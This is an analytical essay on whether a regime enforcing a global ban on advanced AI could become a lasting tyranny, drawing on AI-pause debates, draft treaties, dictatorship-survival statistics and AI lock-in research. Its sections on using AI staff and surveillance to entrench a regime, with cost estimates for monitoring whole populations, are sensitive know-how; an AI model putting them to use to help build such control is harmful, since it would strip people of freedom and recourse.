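# Whether a Regime Without Advanced AI Could Become a Lasting Tyranny

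## The argument that a ban needs a tyranny and a tyranny needs AI

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid the development of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work of officials, officers and researchers. Their proposals vary in duration and scope, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the far end. They regard the arrival of superintelligent AI as almost certain doom. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms, under a treaty of unlimited duration. Someone would have to enforce such a treaty in every country for as long as it ran. Critics have asked what kind of government the enforcer would become, and some fear a world tyranny that nobody could ever remove.

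The fear that a ban on advanced AI would require a lasting tyranny is hard to reconcile with the usual account of how a tyranny could last. Dictatorships have so far ended or at least relaxed, and people who worry about a permanent one mostly think AI would be the reason. A regime that obeyed its own ban would have to do without AI. Either a tyranny could also become permanent using only human beings and ordinary machines, or the two worries are inconsistent.

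### Why a ban might need a police state

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that a long ban needs harsh enforcement. He means legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. Such restrictions need not begin as a permanent ban. The German government meant its 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy to last three months, but it became a phase-out.

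Barnett argues that countries would have strong incentives to defect from an AI ban. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because a country gains by being one. A country that broke an AI ban would gain far more, and Barnett imagines it becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. A long pause would therefore probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against states that refused to join. Since the cost of training AI keeps falling, that government would also have to watch ever smaller groups and police the exchange of research ideas. Barnett concludes that "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades is a global police state, though he adds that this conclusion is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

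This claim is about what a ban requires, and it leaves open how long the police state would last. Barnett does discuss a regime so stable that over centuries its people come to find technological standstill natural and desirable, but he only supposes that stability and doesn't consider the scenario particularly plausible. He does expect the cultural damage to linger, as it has in the former East Germany, where people are still more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification.

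Nora Belrose, another critic of an AI pause, goes further. She writes that the global government needed to enforce a ban "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny" (quoted in Heninger 2023, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*). She gives no reason in that sentence why the tyranny would be permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan had raised a similar worry about global dangers in general on the economics site Econlib (2008). He wrote that people who turn to world government for protection could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

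Bostrom restated the concern in 2026, in milder terms. His paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and it lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that enforcement creates "a strong control apparatus" and the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction. He also writes that the enforcement regime for an internationally agreed prohibition "might also present some risk" of leading eventually to a global totalitarian system. But without tight enforcement, he says, AI development would continue in the least cooperative states and in covert programmes. He also thinks that a tightly enforced ban could become permanent, since the work could not continue anywhere. A permanent ban is a separate worry from a permanent tyranny, and Bostrom doesn't explain how the totalitarian system would keep itself in power.

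Other writers reject the claim that a ban needs a tyranny. Heninger points to industries in which bans or crushing regulation stopped a technology while the rest of society carried on, chiefly American nuclear power after 1978. Barnett cites the same industry to show that regulators can in effect impose an indefinite ban without ever passing one. This did not take a police state. Whether AI could be stopped in the same way depends largely on whether its development will stay as hard to hide as a power station. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, one commenter says that if they learned AI had hardly changed between 2030 and 2230, they would guess first that strong norms, treaties and monitoring of specialised hardware were the cause, rather than a police state. The same commenter would be very surprised by the news, because it would mean that governments could tell dangerous computing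 from harmless computing without watching everyone all the time. Another commenter thinks that states would almost certainly drop the pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so calling for a pause hardly raises the risk. Barnett replies that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarianism looks to him like a fairly common form of government.

Even if Barnett is right that the ban would bring a police state, that state might need advanced AI to last. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, claims that "most — possibly all — plausible routes to stable totalitarianism leverage advanced AI". The claim introduces advice on working in AI governance and isn't backed by a survey of non-AI routes, so it is an informed opinion rather than a finding. The guide's reasoning about how this could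 happen is more useful. For totalitarianism to ruin the whole future, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate much of the world and entrench itself. An enforcer with worldwide powers could achieve that dominance without AI. 80,000 Hours describes such a path, in which governments cede power to international institutions for good reasons and totalitarian actors then take the institutions over. AI seems hardest to replace at the last step, when the regime has to entrench itself.

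Barnett grants in the same discussion that there is "a decent argument that AI enables totalitarianism", and that this would be a reason to prevent AI. But he objects that building a totalitarian state to stop totalitarianism would be self-defeating.

### What counts as an enforcer, and what counts as a tyranny

An AI-prevention authority is a national or international body with the power to detect and stop the development of advanced AI. It need not be tyrannical. In a mild version that Bostrom imagines, the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle. 80,000 Hours suggests shared institutions that monitor where advanced AI is being developed, paired with remote shutdown technology, partly as a defence against dictators. In a harsh version, which Barnett takes from an older essay by Bostrom, every citizen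 wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Machines interpret the feed, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. A mild authority might become harsh because enforcement required it, or a faction might capture it for purposes unrelated to AI.

Tyranny needs narrowing as well. 80,000 Hours treats totalitarianism as one kind of autocracy, marked by the enforced subservience of the entire population to the state. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, draws the line by purpose. Only a small fraction of the brutality of such governments was necessary to keep them in power, he argues, and most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. China under Mao Zedong is a clear case, since the party tried to control work, family life and belief as well as office. Kazakhstan under Nursultan Nazarbayev,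 its president from independence until 2019, was merely authoritarian. He kept rivals away from power without trying to remake how Kazakhs lived. (He did hope to stay around: 80,000 Hours repeats the story that he spent millions of state dollars on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.)

The distinction matters because a regime can stop being totalitarian without falling. Caplan recounts on Econlib (2005) that after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. The Communist Party stayed in power. For anyone who fears an unending totalitarian world, this kind of softening is a partial escape.

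Three weaknesses have tended to end dictatorships. The succession problem is that power must at some point pass from one ruler to the next, which endangers the regime or its aims. Elite defection occurs when officers, officials or party leaders turn against the ruler or refuse to defend the regime. The information problem is that rulers receive false reports because subordinates and citizens fear the consequences of telling the truth.

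Writers on lasting totalitarianism give very uneven attention to succession, elite defection and the information problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) explicitly names succession, along with internal resistance and war. Elite defection comes up mostly in connection with the army. 80,000 Hours observes in a note that military leaders have on occasion resisted orders they thought unjust or tyrannical. There is very little on the information problem. The closest is a claim from Caplan's chapter, highlighted in Bayesian Investor's blog review *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously.

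War is missing from the three because a world authority would have no foreign enemies. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Even without AI, a worldwide tyranny would escape one of the most common ways such regimes end.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case that a ban's enforcer could not become a lasting tyranny runs as follows.

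1. Autocracies fall or soften through the succession problem, elite defection and the information problem.
2. Advanced AI could remove these weaknesses.
3. An authority that enforced a ban on advanced AI would itself lack advanced AI.
4. Nothing else removes the weaknesses well enough.
5. So if the authority became a tyranny, its tyranny would not last.

The conclusion doesn't strictly need the second premise. If these weaknesses bring autocracies down and the authority has no remedy for them, its tyranny will end whether or not AI would have been a remedy. The claim about AI is needed to show that a permanent tyranny is more likely without the ban than with it. If AI weren't a remedy, the ban would offer no special protection.

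We also need to specify how long a tyranny must survive to count as lasting. Belrose speaks of permanence, and 80,000 Hours speaks of centuries or millennia. The relevant notion is lock-in, a state of affairs that, once reached, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. A tyranny that fell after 150 years would not count as lock-in, though it would be appalling for everyone who lived and died under it.

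If Barnett is right that only a police state can sustain the ban for long, then the ban would collapse when the police state does. The argument is reassuring about tyranny, but it is a problem for supporters of a ban because it implies that the ban would be temporary too.

The first premise is an interpretation of history, and Caplan questioned it on Econlib, asking whether totalitarian regimes were inherently short-lived or ended early by accident. It would suggest accident if some regimes had kept totalitarian control through several changes of ruler, or if most had ended through foreign defeat. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Caplan attributes past endings either to military defeat in the Second World War or to new leaders who reduced the degree of totalitarianism. Only the second cause would still operate under a world government.

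The second premise is a forecast. 80,000 Hours argues that a dictator could give an AI control of the armed forces, surveillance and cybersecurity, and that the AI could go on pursuing his goals after his death, with digital error correction to keep them from drifting. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse orders. The forecast would be weakened by evidence that nobody can fix an AI's goals so firmly, that rulers are too afraid of such a system to hand it their armies, or that the same technology helps the opposition more than the police. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the last possibility, since new tools could help resistance movements share information.

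The authority would lack advanced AI only if its enforcers kept to the ban themselves. Bostrom warns that a pause might exempt national security and so push AI work from civilian laboratories into military ones. An authority with such an exemption, or with a secret programme, would have the tool that the argument assumes it has given up. Bostrom thinks an international agreement covering all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid this problem. A ban on developing advanced AI could also leave present-day systems running, so whatever they can do for a police state bears on the fourth premise, that nothing else is good enough.

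A single adequate substitute for AI would refute the premise that a lasting tyranny needs it. One candidate is a well-run human institution. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a post on the book within Orwell's *1984*, Caplan argues that communist regimes gave poor incentives to the makers of consumer goods but solid to excellent ones to the military, the secret police and the border guards, who often performed at a world-class level. Another candidate is a different technology. Caplan would raise his estimate of the risk of a thousand-year world tyranny if governments closely regulated cheap genetic screening for personality traits. The absence of rivals might also serve. On Econlib, Caplan calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity, and adds that such regimes have to expose their potential successors to demoralising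 influences as long as they coexist with non-totalitarian states. A world authority would coexist with no other states, so if contact with freer countries softened earlier successors, global reach alone might partly solve the succession problem.

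## What it means to deny a regime advanced AI

Two premises of the argument are about AI. The first is that advanced AI could remove the weaknesses that have ended dictatorships. The second is that an authority enforcing a ban on advanced AI would have to do without it. Testing the first requires knowing what advanced AI would do for a ruler. The second depends on exactly what the ban forbids, and especially on whether it lets the enforcers keep current AI, meaning the systems that already exist.

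### How advanced AI could hold a regime in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most extensive discussion 80,000 Hours has seen of how a ruler could entrench himself with AI. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. This is a slightly higher bar than the one for advanced AI, which only has to do nearly all intellectual work. The paper doesn't assume superintelligence. It claims that a rich and determined group could build a permanent regime, given time to develop the right kind of AI, but it doesn't predict that anyone will.

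Such a group would start by preserving its aims. A ruler can write his aims down, but writing records too little. For example, nobody can now establish what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology has created. An AI could record far more by questioning the ruler at length about how his principles apply to difficult cases, and later generations could ask it about new ones. If scientists learned to emulate a human brain on a computer, the group could even store the ruler's own mind.

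Keeping the stored mind unchanged is easy and doesn't require AGI. An ordinary computer can hold several copies of every digit and use the value that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the error by a factor of nearly thirty. Keeping copies on several continents protects the record from fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could wipe it out. A regime without AGI could therefore preserve its founder's words intact, but it would lack a reliable way to get his verdict on questions he never considered.

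A regime also needs someone to carry out its aims. At present it must rely on people, who care about their own survival and status as well as the regime's goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI staff could eventually be much more dependable. Designers could build them to pursue a single goal, test copies of them in simulated crises, and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Nobody yet knows how to reliably make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. But a dominant regime would need to solve only a relatively easy version of it. Human-level systems would be good enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because the regime could forbid any competing AI.

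Error correction protects data from damage, but an AI that governs must keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it learns, as people's values do. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. For new or important questions, the regime could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief them in different ways and have them discuss the answer. It could often reset the AIs that do routine work. AIs that needed a long memory would have supervisors that had seen less of the world and so had less opportunity to drift. If some argument kept dividing the copies, the regime could keep its AIs away from that argument or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy or technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part than of the rest. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't exclude every source of drift.

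Preventing disruption comes last, and here they assume that the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Since machines do all the essential work, the population can't bring the regime down by refusing to cooperate, and would have to attack it. The regime could assign one AI to watch each person, but they think much less surveillance would probably do, perhaps only enough to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. It would have little need to censor ideas, because its loyal machines would not be open to persuasion. A regime like this might last for millions of years on Earth.

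If this is right, advanced AI would deal with two of the three weaknesses fairly directly. An AI with the ruler's aims never has to hand over power, and a regime staffed by machines has no officers who might defect. It is less clear whether AI would solve the information problem. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four past sources of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They don't list rulers' false beliefs, but they don't claim that the list is complete.

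Their argument shows at most that AGI would be enough for a lasting tyranny. They decline to claim that AGI is necessary, and they think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas would suffice, or "just the right combination of non-AI technologies". They don't say which technologies these might be, so the remark is weak evidence that a substitute exists. Still, their work doesn't prove that a regime without AGI must fall. They also observe that human institutions have been surprisingly good at pursuing their goals with staff who don't share them, and that many human regimes are quite stable.

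New technologies have often shifted people's values and the balance of power between groups, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. An AI-prevention authority would lack AGI, but its ban might help it last by holding back the technology most likely to cause the next such upheaval.

### A ceiling, a freeze and a rollback

"Denying a regime advanced AI" could mean at least three things. A *ceiling* forbids AI that could replace officials and soldiers but permits everything short of that, so companies could keep improving translation, camera networks and software that sorts through police files. A *freeze* keeps current AI running but forbids more capable general systems. A *rollback* also removes some or all current AI, for example by destroying the specialised chips it runs on.

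Whether a police state could manage without advanced AI depends a good deal on which of these it has accepted. The following table gives a rough judgement of what each would leave available. It assumes a rollback goes far enough to remove systems that can recognise faces or interpret ordinary writing.

| Function | Ceiling | Freeze | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | By machine, with further improvement | By machine | By human readers and keyword searches |
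| Recognising faces | By machine, with further improvement | By machine | By human observers |
| Replacing staff | A growing share of the work, but never nearly all of it | Some clerical work and analysis | Only what ordinary software can do |
| Applying a ruler's aims to new cases | By human interpreters with increasingly good AI advice | By human interpreters with fallible AI advice | By human interpreters with written doctrine |
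| Extending a ruler's life | Human research with improving AI tools | Human research with existing AI tools | Human research alone |

Replacing staff is the hardest of these functions to classify. A ceiling rules out machines that can do nearly all of an official's job, but a regime benefits from much less capable ones. If software does half the censors' work, the regime needs half as many censors and has fewer people to keep loyal. The remaining censors also become harder to replace, which gives each of them more power to obstruct. Such software therefore reduces the number of people a ruler depends on without ending his dependence on people, and only ending it would make a regime as secure as the one in *AGI and Lock-in*.

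Life extension depends least on which form of denial is chosen. No form stops human biologists from studying ageing, though advanced AI might greatly speed up their work. Life extension might not matter much anyway. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age.

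The date of a freeze also matters, because a freeze preserves whatever AI exists when it begins. Each year of delay leaves the enforcers with better tools. If governments froze development only once AI could do nearly all the work of officials and officers, the enforcers would have advanced AI, contrary to the premise.

### What published proposals would leave to their enforcers

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It targets companies trying to build systems that outperform human reasoning, and it borrows principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A limit on the computing power for new systems is in essence a ceiling or a freeze.

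*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It contains fifteen articles with commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train an AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller projects would need no permission. Owners would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia model, in a monitored facility so that the limits could be enforced.

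These limits apply to making new systems and don't require anyone to switch off old ones. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, even though training it took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. Developers have published many of these for anyone to download, so it isn't feasible to stop people from running them. The draft does cap further training of an old model at 10²³ operations, but a regime could stay below that and still adapt an existing model to its own files or its founder's speeches.

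The draft is even more permissive towards specialised AI. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities. Its technical body could authorise training above the strict limit for uses that it considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. Image recognition might escape the rules entirely. Scher and colleagues worry that their definition of AI is too broad, and say that it should not cover "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems". They mean that such systems won't turn into a superintelligence, but a regime could still use image recognition to identify dissidents through street cameras.

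The MIRI draft would therefore freeze the development of general AI systems and set something closer to a ceiling on specialised ones. It would deny its enforcers the loyal AI staff that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument relies on, provided that the enforcers kept the rules and existing systems were not already good enough for the job. It would not deny them machine reading or face recognition, because its articles restrict training, certain research and the handling of chips, but not the surveillance of a population.

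Scher and colleagues also considered having the coalition destroy existing chips and close the factories, which would be close to a rollback. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. The researchers prefer to keep the chips under supervision, because they want to preserve the benefits of existing AI and believe inspectors could verify how people use it. They warn, however, that this preference suits the AI of 2025. Once models can cause catastrophe merely by running, or can automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more invasive.

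Under the draft, such an authority would initially rely on satellites, intercepted signals and other information from member states' intelligence services, because giving an international body a sufficient intelligence capability of its own would be unprecedented. Those services would presumably keep whatever AI they already use. The draft also allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive data centres, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, although the coalition would still have to verify that no dangerous AI development was happening there.

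On the other hand, the number of people to watch would at first be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Interviews, employment checks and protection for whistleblowers might cover groups of that size without a police state. Including employees of the main chip companies raises the estimate to about a million, and including everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI raises it to tens of millions.

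The numbers stay small only while AI development needs many chips, which is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, home computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett, who argues that a long ban ends in a police state, assumes that dangerous projects will keep getting smaller. Scher and colleagues partly agree with him about this mechanism but disagree about whether a ban on research could stop it.

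They also answer the charge that their ban would be authoritarian. They concede that a government could abuse the central control of chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is much worse, since an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made, with little to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. As safeguards they suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the ban to the present course, but it doesn't show that the ban's controls would be safe if a faction captured them, because such a faction would hardly respect limits on its legal powers.

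### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The effect of leaving face recognition out of a ban depends on how much the technology helps a regime. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this in China by comparing local unrest with local government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, they catalogued 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

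"AI-tocracy" reports that after unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest. The purchases also helped the suppliers. MIT's own news service describes a connected cycle in which the technology quells dissent and also increases the country's capacity for innovation.

This is direct evidence that AI far short of human ability can strengthen an autocracy, and it counts against any version of the argument in which a regime without advanced AI has to police its people as Stalin did. The data end in 2020, before governments could use language models to read and summarise ordinary conversation, so the study probably captures only part of what current AI could do. But the study measures protest, and a regime can prevent protests and still lose power when its leader dies or its generals change sides. A fall in local unrest doesn't show whether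 those dangers have become smaller. Of the three weaknesses, protest bears mainly on elite defection, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only if it grows large enough for the regime to order them to.

The MIRI draft would interfere with this loop only slightly. Firms could probably keep improving face recognition, since it is a specific application and might not count as AI at all. But their chips would stop improving, because the draft forbids research into faster or more efficient ones.

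### What it would cost to watch everyone

The neck-worn "freedom tag", the harsh kind of enforcement that Barnett had in mind, comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom devised it for a different danger, in which someone discovers an easy way for an individual to destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy. If even one person in a million is willing to do it and can't be deterred, civilisation survives only if the state intercepts each of them in time. Bostrom sketches the enforcement this would require, and says that he leaves the arguments against it almost entirely aside.

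The tag's software monitors hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When it flags something, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.

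Bostrom calculates that the whole world could wear the tag for less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. At that price, tags for 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed cost, but he thinks falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing may soon make the tag affordable.

Processing language is a much smaller expense. Assume a person speaks 16,000 words a day. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at roughly four tokens for every three English words. A person then speaks about 21,300 tokens a day, or about 7.8 million a year. If a small model costs $0.07 per million tokens, processing everything one person says costs about 54 cents a year, and doing so for 8.2 billion people costs about $4.5 billion. This estimate leaves out the microphones, the network and the software that turns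 sound into text.

The assumed price hardly affects the conclusion. At a dollar per million tokens, the bill would be about $64 billion a year. The price would have to reach $18 per million before reading alone cost Bostrom's $140 per person. A regime might also want the model to use what people said earlier as context. Rereading each person's last thirty days of speech every day would raise the cost, at seven cents per million tokens, to about $16 per person, still well below Bostrom's figure.

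Hardware prices from 2025 give a separate check. A model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs roughly 16 billion operations to read one token. If H100 chips average half the speed that Scher and colleagues give, about 65,000 of them could process everything people say worldwide as they say it. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at around $500,000, so 65,000 would cost about $2 billion, plus buildings and electricity. They describe single data centres with more than 100,000. Their draft would allow such a centre to run an old model all day, with inspectors present to confirm that nobody was training a new one.

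Reading is cheap partly because the model is so limited that it might flag a joke about an assassination and miss a real plot discussed in private slang. A model with human judgement would cost far more to run. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, about $10 an hour could rent computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost $87,600 a year, and watching everyone in the world would cost about $720 trillion, several times the world's annual output. They expect this cost to fall, since the price of computation has historically dropped by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. At those rates, constant watch would cost between about $290 and $14,600 per person a year after one decade.

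A regime that kept the MIRI rules could not count on sophisticated AI surveillance becoming cheaper. The rules would forbid such a system if it needed a new and more capable general model, and they would also forbid research that makes chips cheaper to run. They would let the United States and China jointly cap the number of chips made each year. While the rules lasted, surveillance would be cheap but unsophisticated. Software could flag a remark, but people would still have to work out what it meant.

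Staffing the monitoring stations would take a lot of people. Bostrom doesn't say how many freedom officers there would be, but suppose that at any moment the software flags one wearer in a thousand as suspicious. Officers would then have to watch 8.2 million feeds at once. With one officer per feed and a forty-hour week, that would take about 34 million officers. If better software reduced false alarms enough to lower the rate to one in a hundred thousand, the stations would need about 340,000. Even then, officers would have to decide whether to send the police, and the police would have to go. In Bostrom's sketch, AI and other people closely watch the officers too.

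## How long dictatorships last and what ends them

A regime that has to staff its monitoring stations with people is in much the same position as earlier dictatorships, so their history is the best evidence of how long it might last. The first premise of the argument is that autocracies fall or soften through the succession problem, elite defection and the information problem. History clearly supports the weaker claim that most dictatorships don't last long. But a lasting tyranny would be an exception, so the average lifespan of dictatorships is a poor guide to whether such a regime is possible.

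### Rulers, regimes and totalitarian control

The length of a dictatorship can mean leader survival, which is how long one ruler stays in power, or regime survival, which is how long the same group and rules of government stay in power across changes of leader. It can also mean how long the regime tried to control the whole of social life. In the Soviet Union, the regime survived Stalin's death in 1953 but no longer tried to control social life as completely.

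Stalin died after a stroke in 1953, and the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years. Caplan points out on Econlib that killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin's death. In 1964 party insiders replaced Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev, and the regime survived. A list of leaders' exits would therefore include 1953 and 1964, but the regime itself ended only in 1991. Totalitarian control began to weaken soon after 1953, but softening is gradual and has no exact date.

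80,000 Hours says in a guide that the Soviets controlled Russia for 79 years, but 1917 to 1991 is 74 years. The error is small, but correcting it shows that North Korea's Kim dynasty, which the guide puts at 76 years and counting, has already outlasted Soviet rule.

Political scientists call an unbroken stretch of autocracy an autocratic spell. One spell can contain several regimes, as in Iran, where a monarchy ruled from 1925 to 1979 and a government of clerics followed. The spell may matter more than the regime to people living under a tyranny, since new tyrants bring them little relief. But the regime matters more for lock-in, because every change of regime is a chance for the country to take another direction.

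### The record since 1946

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz identify 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. If one general overthrows another from the same inner circle, they count a change of leader. If the coup also moves power to a different group, such as officers from another ethnic group, they count a change of regime.

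The median regime lasted 14 years. Rulers lasted about seven years on average, half as long as regimes. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, had a median of only eight years. Monarchies and dominant-party regimes lasted about as long as a typical autocratic spell, which had a median length of 23 years by one measure. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies, though the figure for monarchies is rough because it is based on 19 of them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) add in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that military-led regimes become more durable when power shifts towards one person.

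Dictatorships often survive a change of leader, and those that fall are often replaced by another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. Democracy became a more likely outcome after the Cold War, when it followed about two in three breakdowns of dominant-party regimes and half of those of personalist regimes.

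Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force (a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion) gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended because they lost an election or their own insiders changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues warn that they haven't controlled for other differences between these countries. Force ended more than 60% of dominant-party regimes and more than 80% of personalist ones, so highly centralised dictatorships usually end in a way that tends to be followed by another dictatorship.

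Foreign conquest rarely ends dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues list only three that collapsed because of foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. A world authority would therefore gain less from having no foreign enemies than the fate of Hitler and Mussolini implies. The absence of other countries would also make its ruler harder to remove peacefully. Dictators who expect punishment are less willing to negotiate, and an outside power can sometimes help by offering safe exile. Among leaders whose regimes gave way to a new autocracy, 38% went into exile, 22% went to jail and 14% died. A world ruler would have no other country to flee to, and so would have more reason to fight on.

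In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik looks at how rulers, rather than regimes, lose power. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by non-constitutional means, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68% of the 303. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, whether the plotters came from the army, the government or the dictator's inner circle. Popular uprisings removed another 32 leaders, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

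This is the best statistical evidence that elite defection is dangerous, but the 68% leaves out rulers who died naturally, lost an election or handed power to an heir. Stalin isn't counted, and Svolik observes that rulers who have gathered as much power as he had rarely fall to their own allies. A coup against the ruler also doesn't have to end the regime, as Khrushchev's removal shows. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have accounted for a smaller share of exits since the Cold War and popular protest for a larger share. They think one likely cause is that Western powers changed their foreign policy, which could not happen in a world with a single government.

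Neither data set has a category for the information problem. If a ruler's subordinates hid the signs of a revolt until it was too late, Svolik's count would show only an uprising. The data sets also have no category for totalitarian control, since Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by who holds power, not by how much they repress. The evidence that totalitarian control softens therefore comes from a few cases, mainly the Soviet Union and China.

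Softening might also hasten the regime's end. Knutsen and Nygård (2015), in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival*, find that semi-democracies are less durable than either autocracies or democracies. A ruler who knew this would have a reason not to share power. But he could relax control over daily life without sharing power, as Deng Xiaoping did, and the finding doesn't suggest that this endangers the regime.

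### What a yearly risk of falling implies

A regime's yearly risk of falling can be used to compare a record that covers decades with fears of tyranny lasting millennia. If a regime has the same chance *r* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. Geddes and colleagues count 280 regimes, of which 54 were still in power in 2010 and the other 226 had ended. Dividing 226 by the 4,587 country-years in the data gives a yearly risk of about 4.9%.

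| Yearly risk | Half have fallen after about | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 1 in a million | Practically none |
| 5% (all autocracies, roughly) | 14 years | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |

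The 14 years in the second row agree with the median that Geddes and colleagues report. The same arithmetic roughly works for autocratic spells. If slightly under half of breakdowns lead to democracy, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy is about 2.4%, and half of all autocratic spells should end within about 28 years. One standard measure of democracy also gives a median spell of 28 years.

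To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of ending about seventy times lower than the average since 1946. If every regime faced roughly the average risk, a thousand-year tyranny would not be a concern, with or without AI.

### Why a constant risk misleads

Regimes don't all face the same risk of falling, and over long periods these differences greatly affect how many survive. Suppose half of all regimes have a yearly risk of 10% and the other half 1%, so the average at the start is 5.5%. After fifty years, about 60% of the sturdy regimes are left, but only one in two hundred of the fragile ones. The average risk among the survivors is now about 1.1%, although no regime has become any safer. About 1 in 23,000 of the sturdy regimes would last a thousand years, which would be practically impossible if every regime had a yearly risk of 5.5%. The chance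 of a very long tyranny therefore depends almost entirely on how sturdy the sturdiest regimes can be, and the median of 14 years is very little help in estimating that.

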